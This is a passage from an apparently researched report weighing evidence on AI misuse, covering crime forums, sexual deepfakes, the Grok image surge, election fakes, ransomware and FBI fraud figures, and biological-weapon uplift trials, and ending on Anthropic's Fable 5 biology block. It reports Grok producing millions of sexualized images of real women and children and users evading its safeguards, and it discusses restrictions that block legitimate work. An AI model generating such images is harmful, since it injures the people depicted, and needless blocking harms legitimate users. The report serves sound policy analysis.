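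**Different dates** matter too, because Dupont and colleagues' data stop in July 2025 and the Dread data in January 2026, before the stronger models of 2026 came out. Hughes and colleagues partly tested this explanation by adding threads up to July 10, 2026. They found that criminals, like legitimate programmers, began using Claude widely for coding in January, but mostly for ordinary programming. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. The 2026 threads looked less like the companies' cases than they should have if better models alone explained the difference.

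This later evidence is more limited, however, because the researchers read only 575 of the threads in the extended sample, and a language model had picked 548 of those. They had earlier found this selection method misleading when used alone. It may have made AI coding look more common than it was. It is less likely to have made the researchers miss successful novices, since the model was used to find people whom AI had helped.

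There are also signs of change since July. In the 2025 data, Hughes and colleagues found no serious hacking tools for sale with a language model built in. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight has since found an autonomous hacking tool for sale in criminal forums, running on stolen API keys. Bitsight also saw a 67 percent rise in talk about AI agents, which means little by itself. The tool, however, is the kind of product that Hughes and colleagues said they would expect to see if AI were giving criminals a real advantage. A single product does not show that a market has formed, and its buyers may be as disappointed as WormGPT's were.

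**Different incentives** probably explain the least. Security companies profit when customers are worried, and some do sound alarmed. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports on a surge in AI crime tools described by Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection. But *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) reports that Sophos, which also sells security products, analyzed underground forums and found hackers worried about losing work to AI. ReliaQuest's account of the obstacles to building AI attack tools is also fairly calm for a security company.

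Academics have their own leanings. Hughes and colleagues think that much of the talk about AI risk is hype that helps AI companies raise money, which may make them more willing to believe forum users who call AI useless. But Lin and colleagues, also academics, describe their results in more alarming terms than their count of forum listings justifies. Incentives seem to affect a report's tone and choice of cases more than which side it takes.

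Researchers could learn more by observing what the same attackers ask for and what they do with the answers. The security group Cisco Talos has begun to do this. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyzes prompt logs from attackers' computers, which come from several companies' AI tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. No single developer can see all of that activity, and the logs do not depend on what attackers choose to tell a forum. But they cover only attackers whose computers Talos could get data from, and those are probably the careless ones.

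## What victim reports and incident records show

Victим reports and incident records are evidence about harm, which restrictions are supposed to reduce, while developers' records and criminal forums are evidence about attackers. A count of victims can include people harmed with any model, including open-weight ones. But it includes only cases where someone notices the harm, reports it and recognizes that AI had a part in it, which happens fairly reliably for sexual images made without consent and very unreliably for ransomware.

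### Sexual images made without consent

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2 percent, or about 350 people, said that someone had made such images of them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The random error in that percentage is about 0.2 percentage points either way, but other errors are harder to estimate. Victims who don't know the images exist will answer no, and a few respondents may have counted pictures edited without AI. Researchers have little to check the figure against, because few studies have asked about the making of such images, as *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) notes.

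Umbach and colleagues, who ran the survey, reported in 2024 that 1.8 percent of respondents admitted to this kind of behavior themselves. The earlier example of a safety classifier assumed one attacker per 100,000 users, and only 1 percent of the users it flagged were attackers. If 1.8 percent of users were offenders, about 95 percent of the users flagged by the same classifier would be offenders. Fewer people will offend in any one month than have ever done so, but even with one offender per 1,000 users, about half of those flagged would be offenders. The harm is also clear from the request itself when someone asks a model to undress a photo of a classmate, whereas a beginner who asks for malware may be a student.

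Other counts measure demand. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudify" sites, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. He reported more than 200 million visits to the sites in six months. Visits don't measure the number of victims, because one person may return every day and another may leave without making anything. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of particular people, with just under 15 million downloads since late 2022. The researchers examined more than 2,000 of these models in detail and found that 96 percent targeted women, including Instagram users with few followers. These downloads are better evidence of misuse than downloads of general-purpose uncensored models, because a stranger has few innocent uses for a model of one private person's face.

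### How researchers counted the Grok images

On December 29, 2025, X released a feature for altering real photos with the chatbot Grok. Two days later Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and users flooded the chatbot with requests to do the same to photos of women and children. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from a company that collects posts on X. They found 311,762 Grok images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

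The journalists then estimated how many of these were sexual. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. Their conservative estimate was 41 percent, or 1.8 million images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It classed 65 percent of the sample as sexual, which scales up to about 3 million images.

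These estimates are closer than they look because the New York Times counted only women, while the Center also counted men and children. The Center's figure for women alone was almost 2 million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The Center's estimate for children is less precise because its sample contained only 101 sexualized images of children. That scales up to about 23,000, but chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

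None of these figures is a count of victims. The Center did not see the prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell whether a picture showed a real person, whether that person had consented, or whether the original was already sexualized. Many images may also show the same woman. Mr. Deepfakes, a large forum for fake sexual videos that closed in 2025, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak, or about 11 each. At that ratio, 1.8 million images would show about 160,000 women, but nobody has measured the ratio on X. However, both counts leave out anything people made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

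This uncertainty hardly affects whether the need is real. Even if nine out of ten of the images were consensual or showed invented people, that would leave 180,000 nonconsensual images of real people from nine days on one website.

The new feature and Musk's publicity came at almost the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the surge. X limited the feature on its site to paying users in the second week of January, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. X then barred images of real people in revealing clothing. After that, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website stayed open, so some users probably moved there. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind such images, cites a January report about a Telegram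 channel whose members kept finding new ways around Grok's safeguards.

Researchers can count even harm this visible only if a platform allows it. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked his organization, AlgorithmWatch, from researching such images. Musk also sued the Center in 2023 over an earlier study that used data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026.

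Victims' complaints to platforms would be a poor substitute, because victims have little reason to complain if platforms don't act. In an experiment that *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) cites, Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as nonconsensual nudity and half as copyright violations. X removed all the images reported as copyright violations within about a day, but none of those reported as nonconsensual nudity in three weeks.

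### The European Union's ban

In May 2026, European Union lawmakers and member states agreed to ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) connects the agreement to the outrage over Grok. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), the ban is part of Regulation 2026/1744, which amends the EU's AI Act and entered into force on July 27. The ban began to apply on December 2.

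The EU ban covers more than apps built to make sexual deepfakes. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the May agreement also prohibits selling an AI system without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images. A general-purpose image generator could therefore break the law even if its developer never intended that use. This broader scope fits the need, because the Grok images came from a general-purpose chatbot, which a ban on specialized apps alone would not have covered.

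Lawmakers could also show unusually easily that the ban was needed. Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament who led work on the law, said in the Parliament's *AI Act* announcement that the apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women". Surveys of victims, surveys of offenders and counts of images all support his claim, and legitimate users lose little when a model refuses to undress strangers in photos. This doesn't establish whether the ban will reduce the harm. It can reach companies that sell in Europe, but not the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

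### Election deepfakes in 2024 and after

The best-known attempt to judge how much AI-generated fakes disrupted the 2024 elections reached a much less alarming conclusion than many people had expected. A few fakes did draw a lot of attention, such as a recorded call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections. They found that half of them, 39, were not meant to deceive anyone. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI-generated presenters so that the government could not retaliate against real ones. A rule against all AI-generated political content would have blocked these cases along with the deceptive ones. ChatGPT's refusal to draw candidates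 similarly blocked cartoons as well as fakes.

Kapoor and Narayanan then asked whether the other 39 had needed AI. They estimated that hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor to make something similar would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each case, so the uplift in the break-even formula was small. This argument is convincing for a single fake recording aimed at a whole state, because a campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars. It is weaker for an operation that wants a different message for each of 10,000 voters, because the savings add up. A database of reported cases also leaves out fakes that spread in private chats and that no journalist saw.

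The study's count of cases cannot rule out that a deepfake changed a result. To do that, researchers would have to know how many voters saw a fake, believed it and voted differently. OpenAI found no viral operation against the US election that used its models, which is consistent with the study's count.

A fake video in the Irish presidential election of October 2025 came closer to what people had feared. It appeared days before the vote and imitated a news broadcast showing the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She still won, with about 63 percent of first-preference votes, but the same video might matter in a race decided by a few hundred votes, and AI video has improved a great deal since 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan's count is therefore a reason to doubt that voters needed a broad restriction in 2024, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they need one in later elections.

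Some people object that counting fakes misses the main harm, which is that voters stop trusting real recordings. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photo of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. A database of deepfakes would not include this case, because the photo was real. Researchers call the advantage politicians gain from such denials the **liar's dividend**.

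In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians can win back support by dismissing real scandals as fake. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read or watched reports of real scandals. Some then saw the politician dismiss the report as false. The denial won back some support when the report was in writing, but it mostly failed against video, and it did not lower people's general trust in the media. False denials are therefore a real harm that counts of fakes miss. But they are a weaker reason to restrict image and video generators, since they worked best against text, which politicians could call fake long before AI. The experiments tested one denial at a time, so years of convincing fakes might still have a larger effect.

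### The claim that AI drives 80 percent of ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until someone pays. In an April 2025 working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues reported that 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83 percent, came from "threat actors utilizing AI". Two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the security company Safe Security wrote the paper.

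Nobody had examined the 2,811 attacks for signs of AI, so the percentage is less carefully measured than its two decimal places suggest. The 2,272 is the total number of attacks by eight groups that the paper labels as users of AI, including 815 by LockBit. If a member of LockBit had once asked a chatbot to translate an email, this method would count all 815 attacks as AI-driven.

The 2024 attacks by the ten ransomware groups in the paper's table add up to exactly 2,811, so the total also appears to cover only those groups. The 80.83 percent is the share of attacks by these ten chosen groups that came from eight of them. It would not be the share of all ransomware attacks even if the labels were right.

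The evidence for the labels was also thin. For several groups, the paper cites advisories from the US government's cybersecurity agency, but Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, reports that none of them mentions AI. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cites a web page warning that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a prediction about the following year. The source for Funksec is stronger, a security firm's report on the group's use of AI, but Funksec accounts for only 74 attacks, or 2.6 percent of the total. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, although both date from 2017 and spread through ordinary code.

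Security researchers noticed the paper in October 2025. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports that Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many of these groups, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and objected that it said, without evidence, that almost every major group used AI. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known researcher, wrote that he had laughed at the title and then laughed harder at the methodology. MIT Sloan took the paper down within days and replaced it with a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". The school also removed references to the paper from Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, an article on its website. Michael Siegel, the lead author, replied that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it".

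The second point is reasonable, and the first may well be true. But a reader who trusted the figure would have concluded that blocking help with ransomware could prevent up to four fifths of attacks. Most of those attacks would probably have happened anyway, because these groups were attacking hundreds of organizations with tools that nobody has shown to depend on AI. The paper recommended that companies buy more advanced defenses, which gave Safe Security a commercial interest in a high number, but the method would have been just as bad if a university had used it alone.

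### The FBI's figures for AI-related fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from the public, and in 2025 it began to mark those that involve AI. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. They accounted for 2.2 percent of all complaints and 4.3 percent of all losses.

| Type of crime | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | Share | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
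|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million |
| Romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million |
| Business email fraud | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% | $0 |
| **All complaints** | **1,008,597** | **22,364** | **2.2%** | **$893 million** |

For ransomware, the share is 0.4 percent, compared with 80.83 percent in the working paper. Neither figure measures how often AI was involved, because the working paper attributed to AI everything a group did, while the complaints depend on what the victim noticed. A company whose files are locked sees a ransom note but cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the ransomware.

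The label "AI related" also covers more than crimes committed with AI. The FBI applies it when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". That includes a complaint from a woman who recognized a faked video of a celebrity. It would also include one from a man who lost his savings to a fake company that promised him an AI trading program, even if the swindler used no AI. Cases like the second may be common, since investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the AI-related losses.

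The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment frauds involve large losses, and they are nearly three times as common among AI-related complaints as among complaints in general. Without them, the average loss is about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints, so the higher overall average is not evidence that AI makes fraud twice as profitable.

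The FBI believes that its count of AI-related fraud is too low, and romance fraud supports this better than the evidence the FBI gives. Scammers on criminal forums describe using AI for romance fraud, yet only 2.7 percent of romance fraud complaints mention it, and a victim who believed he was talking to a real woman probably never asked who wrote her messages. The FBI instead compares the $632 million in investment fraud complaints that mention AI with the more than $8 billion that victims lost to all investment fraud. It takes the gap as proof that many victims don't realize AI was involved, but the gap would be the same if most investment frauds involved no AI.

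Underreporting lowers the figures further. The FBI notes that shame and fear often keep victims of sexual blackmail from reporting it. Companies hit by ransomware sometimes report no losses, and those that do usually leave out lost business and repairs. The number of AI-related frauds equals the number of complaints times the share that really involved AI, divided by the share of victims who complain, and divided again by the share of those who recognize AI. If half of the 22,364 complaints really involved AI, a fifth of victims complained and a quarter of them recognized it, there were about 224,000 cases. If only a quarter involved AI, 80 percent of victims complained and 80 percent of them recognized it, there were about 8,700. The published figures are consistent with both estimates.

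The FBI's figures cannot yet show a trend in AI fraud because the FBI did not record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024. Next year's figure will probably be higher, but some of the increase may come from victims mentioning AI more often because they have read more about AI fraud.

Even a perfect count of frauds involving AI would not measure uplift, the harm that AI added. Suppose the $893 million figure is exactly right, and victims would have kept 10 percent of that money if the scammers had lacked AI. Restrictions that prevented half of this added harm would save victims about $45 million a year. If AI only saved the scammers effort and victims would have lost just as much without it, restrictions would save victims nothing. Investigators could narrow this range by taking a random sample of solved fraud cases, examining the offenders' computers and recording what AI did in each case. Solved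 cases overrepresent careless offenders, but this method would not rely on victims, who never saw the scammers' tools, to identify AI use.

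## Biological weapons: evidence where there are few cases to count

Biological attacks are too rare for investigators to study a random sample of them, as they can with frauds that police have solved. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist has ever caused an epidemic that killed thousands of people, the kind of attack that most worries AI developers. Anyone assessing the need to restrict AI models in biology has to rely on smaller attacks, failed plots, intelligence reports, experiments with volunteers and experts' forecasts.

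### Attacks and plots since 1990

*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 2001), a survey of the illicit use of biological agents in the 20th century, described a dispute that has changed little since. Many policymakers believed it was "only a matter of time" before a terrorist used a biological agent to cause mass casualties, while other analysts pointed to the record of actual cases.

Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a database run by START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland. It covers 593 events between 1990 and 2024 in which people outside governments used, or plotted to use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials as weapons. Of these events, 132 (about 22 percent) involved a biological agent, and 28 of those led to an attack or attempted attack.

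| Type of event, 1990–2024 | Number | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and plots involving a biological agent | About 132 | 3.8 |
| Biological attacks and attempts | 28 | 0.8 |
| Biological attacks that killed 100,000 people or more | 0 | Below 0.086 (95 percent upper bound) |

The bound in the last row comes from the rule of three. After 35 years without a case, the yearly chance of such an attack could still be as high as 3/35, or 8.6 percent. Showing from the record alone that the chance is below 0.3 percent would take 1,000 years without a case.

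Smaller attacks have been rare too. Binder knows of 546 deaths from the 284 attacks and attempts of all four types, or about 16 a year. About half of the biological events involved toxins, which are poisons made by living things and do not spread from person to person. Every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has used only toxins. Ideologically motivated events of all four types have become less common since about 2000, and no year after 2017 has had more than ten.

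Few of the attackers Binder studied had both the intent and the means. Binder finds that they generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills, and that sophisticated work with biological agents was extremely rare and limited to crimes involving insiders. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale, but it tried to make biological weapons and failed. It then released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to the FBI, the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory, who already had the skill and the materials.

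People who plan biological attacks also give up or get caught more often than people who plan chemical attacks. Based on Binder's percentages, about 52 percent of the events involving chemicals reached an attack or an attempt, compared with 21 percent of those involving biological agents. Much of the argument about AI concerns what stopped the other four-fifths of the biological projects.

The database has gaps because START uses only public sources. Police may keep a foiled plot secret, and someone who gave up early may never have been noticed. The count of attacks is therefore probably more complete than the count of plots, and the true failure rate of biological projects may be higher than four out of five.

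### State programs

Governments have the laboratories and trained staff that most terrorists lack. In its annual threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judges that China, North Korea and Russia probably maintain the ability to produce and use traditional pathogens and toxins. It describes North Korea as still pursuing agents that cause highly contagious diseases, and China and Russia as having done so in the past. Most states with chemical or biological programs developed the weapons for limited uses such as targeted killings, although some have recently pursued larger programs for battlefield use.

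The same assessment's several pages on terrorism mention no biological plot. The agencies think the most likely terrorist attack in the United States is one by a lone person already living there. The assessment is the public version of a secret one, so it may leave out plots the agencies know about.

State scientists and lone novices are different populations, so counting one group does not show how large the other is. They also need different help. A chatbot that explains basic laboratory work adds nothing to a state program, whose staff can already do that work, but it might help a beginner a great deal.

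The only detailed public evidence of this kind from a developer concerns working scientists, several with links to states. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which researchers used Claude for biology that could support either medicine or weapons. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, and did not claim that anyone intended harm. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

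Experts who read the cases disagreed about them. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz, New York Times) quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, who said that nobody could tell from the report what relationship, if any, the research had to a weapons program. The pathogens were current public health threats, so scientists have good reasons to study them, and the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. The researchers hid their identities, but they would have had to do so even for harmless work, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries.

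Koblentz's reading is the safer one, since Anthropic did not determine what the research was for and might not have been able to even with the researchers' full cooperation. Anthropic points out that the Soviet Union's biological weapons program employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A developer can't find harmful intent in a scientist's messages if the scientist doesn't know what the work is for.

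The cases provide some evidence about what restrictions achieve. In one, safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models confined a researcher to its weakest ones, and the company judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical. The safeguards seem to have reduced uplift there. In another, the people running a service for scientists set it up to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so the safeguard seems to have displaced those requests.

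### Experiments with volunteers

Researchers can measure uplift without finding any attackers. They recruit volunteers, randomly assign some to use an AI model and the rest to use only the internet, and compare how well the two groups do on tasks that resemble parts of an attack. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

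The best-known early experiments date from the beginning of 2024, and both tested written planning. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students questions about creating a biological threat. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher for accuracy than those with only the internet, by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The research organization RAND asked small teams to plan a large biological attack and also found no significant difference between teams with and without a chatbot. RAND used public versions of its chatbots, which refused some requests, so its result reflects both the models' ability and their safeguards. OpenAI used a version with fewer safeguards, which better tests whether safeguards are needed. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the models they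 tested are several generations old.

AI models then improved quickly on written tests. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 did better in early 2025 than 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. People without training also did much better on such tests with a model's help, for example in the study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026).

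The study's 57 participants were all novices in biology. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those without, and they beat experts on several of the tests.

An attacker also has to do laboratory work by hand, which the novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did not do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked through tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories use routinely. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Nobody taught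 either group how to do the tasks.

The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a gap that small. The group with models did better at growing human cells (69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent) and got further on almost every intermediate step. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made people less successful, to 2.62.

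So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 and 40 percent. With the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The measured uplift, *u* in the break-even formula, was about −0.014, but a rough calculation from the counts suggests the true value could be as high as about 0.06. The earlier catastrophe example needed an uplift of only 0.001. A trial using these tasks would need nearly a million people in each group to detect a difference that small.

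A later reanalysis makes the result less reassuring. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have planned the task correctly but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that poor laboratory technique was the main obstacle. The reanalysis found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41 percent, not 21 percent. Many of the others had received wrong advice from the models, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. But people who chose a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work, so correcting everyone's plan might not have raised the others' success rate to 41 percent.

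In Anthropic's 2026 test of its Mythos Preview model, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans when they used the model and 0.37 when they had only the internet, although graders judged none of the plans fully workable. If the most likely attacker is an insider, as the anthrax letters suggest, trials with novices may be testing the wrong people.

No experiment of this kind can measure misuse demand. Active Site advertised for volunteers and paid them by the hour, so the number who took part depended on its budget, not on how many people want to make a weapon. The volunteers received all their materials and had no reason to fear arrest, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. But they had only eight weeks, and a determined attacker might keep trying for years.

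### Experts' forecasts

Neither history nor experiments can give the chance of a catastrophe, so some researchers ask experts to estimate it. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with good forecasting records, for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent when they assumed that AI models had gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

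The record since 1990 cannot show which number is closer to the truth. If the yearly chance of such an epidemic were 0.3 percent, the chance of seeing none in 35 years would be 90 percent. If the yearly chance were 1.5 percent, the chance of seeing none would still be 59 percent.

The two forecasts differ by 1.2 percentage points, so safeguards for AI could remove at most that much risk. For an event that kills 100,000 people, that is 1,200 expected deaths a year. At $9 million per life, the value from the earlier break-even calculation, preventing them would be worth about $11 billion a year. If the forecasts are right, even a restriction that removed only a tenth of the added risk would be worth about $1.1 billion a year and could justify a large cost.

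GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* arrives at a similar range using historical cases as well as experts' estimates. In its model, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The increase depends on the assumption that AI enables another 10 percent of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that the AI models of 2025 could enable that many people to make such a virus, since even the top of its rough range was an increase of six percentage points, on easier tasks.

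Forecasts can also be tested against results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial before they were known. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

| Who made the forecast | Success with the internet only (median forecast) | Success with AI models as well (median forecast) |
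|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

All the groups expected the models to help more than they did. The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, made the least accurate forecasts of how many novices would succeed, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain.

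Active Site's result is a reason to distrust the jump from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. The specialists tied that jump partly to a score on a troubleshooting test. o3 was already outscoring nearly all virologists on such questions when Active Site gave it to novices, yet it did not measurably help them finish the work. A high test score was therefore a poor sign that novices could do the work with the model's help, at least in 2025.

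After learning the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. In the first round, a quarter of them had put the chance at 0.005 percent or lower and another quarter at 1 percent or higher, a 200-fold difference. Their estimates were noticeably closer together after they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. Their definition also included accidents such as laboratory leaks, so even a perfect forecast would overstate the risk from attackers.

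### Does the record understate future demand?

People who accept all of this evidence can still disagree about whether past attacks are a good guide to future ones. On one view, few people have ever wanted to use biological weapons, and a lack of information seldom stopped those who did. The U.S. Intelligence Community estimates that al-Qa'ida and ISIS have between 27,000 and 46,000 members in total. These groups are willing to kill strangers, but they have hardly used biological weapons because bombs, guns and vehicles are easier and more reliable. An AI model would change that choice only if it made biological weapons more attractive than these alternatives, not just easier to build than before. Aum Shinrikyo's failure also suggests that money and scientific training are not enough to carry out a successful biological attack.

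The opposing view is that attackers avoided biology because it was too hard, and AI may be making it easier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so society should not rely on attackers' inexperience for protection. Binder's finding that attackers generally lacked skills is consistent with both views. If lack of skill explains why so many projects failed, an AI model that patiently taught those skills could help future projects succeed.

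Based on the START figures, if biological projects had reached an attack as often as chemical ones did, there would have been about 69 biological attacks and attempts since 1990 instead of 28, or two a year instead of 0.8. About half of the biological projects involved toxins, which cannot cause an epidemic, so most of the extra attacks would probably have been small. This rough estimate covers only discovered plots, so it leaves out anyone who thought of a biological attack but never began because they assumed it was impossible.

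The first view is more convincing about the past. Very few people have tried biological weapons, and many who wanted mass casualties chose other weapons. It is much weaker as a prediction, because a low count from a period when biology was hard cannot show what people would do if it became easy. Supporters of the second view still have to show that AI has removed the barrier, which the trial of 2025 models did not do. Anthropic treats the uncertainty as a reason for caution. It says it can no longer be sure that its current models are unable to give dangerous help, and it restricts many biology questions on Claude Fable 5.

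### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A repeat of the laboratory trial with current models would help most. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters' median estimate of the yearly risk would rise to 0.7 percent if 25 percent of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without. A trial the size of the first would almost certainly detect a gap that large. The forecasters did not expect such a gap soon. They predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11 percent in 2030. A similar trial with trained biologists would cover the people who are already closest to having the means.

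Such trials could show that the barrier has fallen, but not that anyone would take advantage of it. To find that out, researchers would have to watch for a change in which weapons attackers choose. If biology kept its 22 percent share of about ten events a year, there would be roughly two biological plots or attacks a year. If AI doubled that to four, researchers would have about a two in three chance of seeing a total too high to attribute to chance after three years. It would take longer if police took time to publish the cases. Developers might notice sooner if people with stated plans to harm others asked for this kind of help, especially on models with weak safeguards. The cases Anthropic has published so far involve professional scientists, not people with such plans.

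Binder suggests that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do. Researchers could also go through court files and interviews to find out why each of the roughly 100 biological projects that never reached an attack ended. If most of the plotters lost interest, were arrested early or could not get materials, a chatbot would have made little difference. If many of them had the materials and kept failing at steps that a good adviser could have corrected, the same plots would be more dangerous today.

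## What restrictions cost legitimate users

Legitimate users are much easier to study than attackers, because they have no reason to hide and often complain in public. In the break-even formula, their loss depends on how many requests they make, how often the safeguard wrongly blocks one (*f*) and how much each mistake harms them (*c*). The best-documented recent case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with a block on almost all questions about biology.

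### Fable 5's biology block

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with all safeguards in place, and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organizations with some safeguards lifted. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that classifiers would check each request to Fable 5. If they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer it and the user would see a notice.

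Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons on earlier models. It said it went further because it was concerned that well-resourced attackers would seek help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. For example, models of this class beat specialized protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The viruses in the test deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

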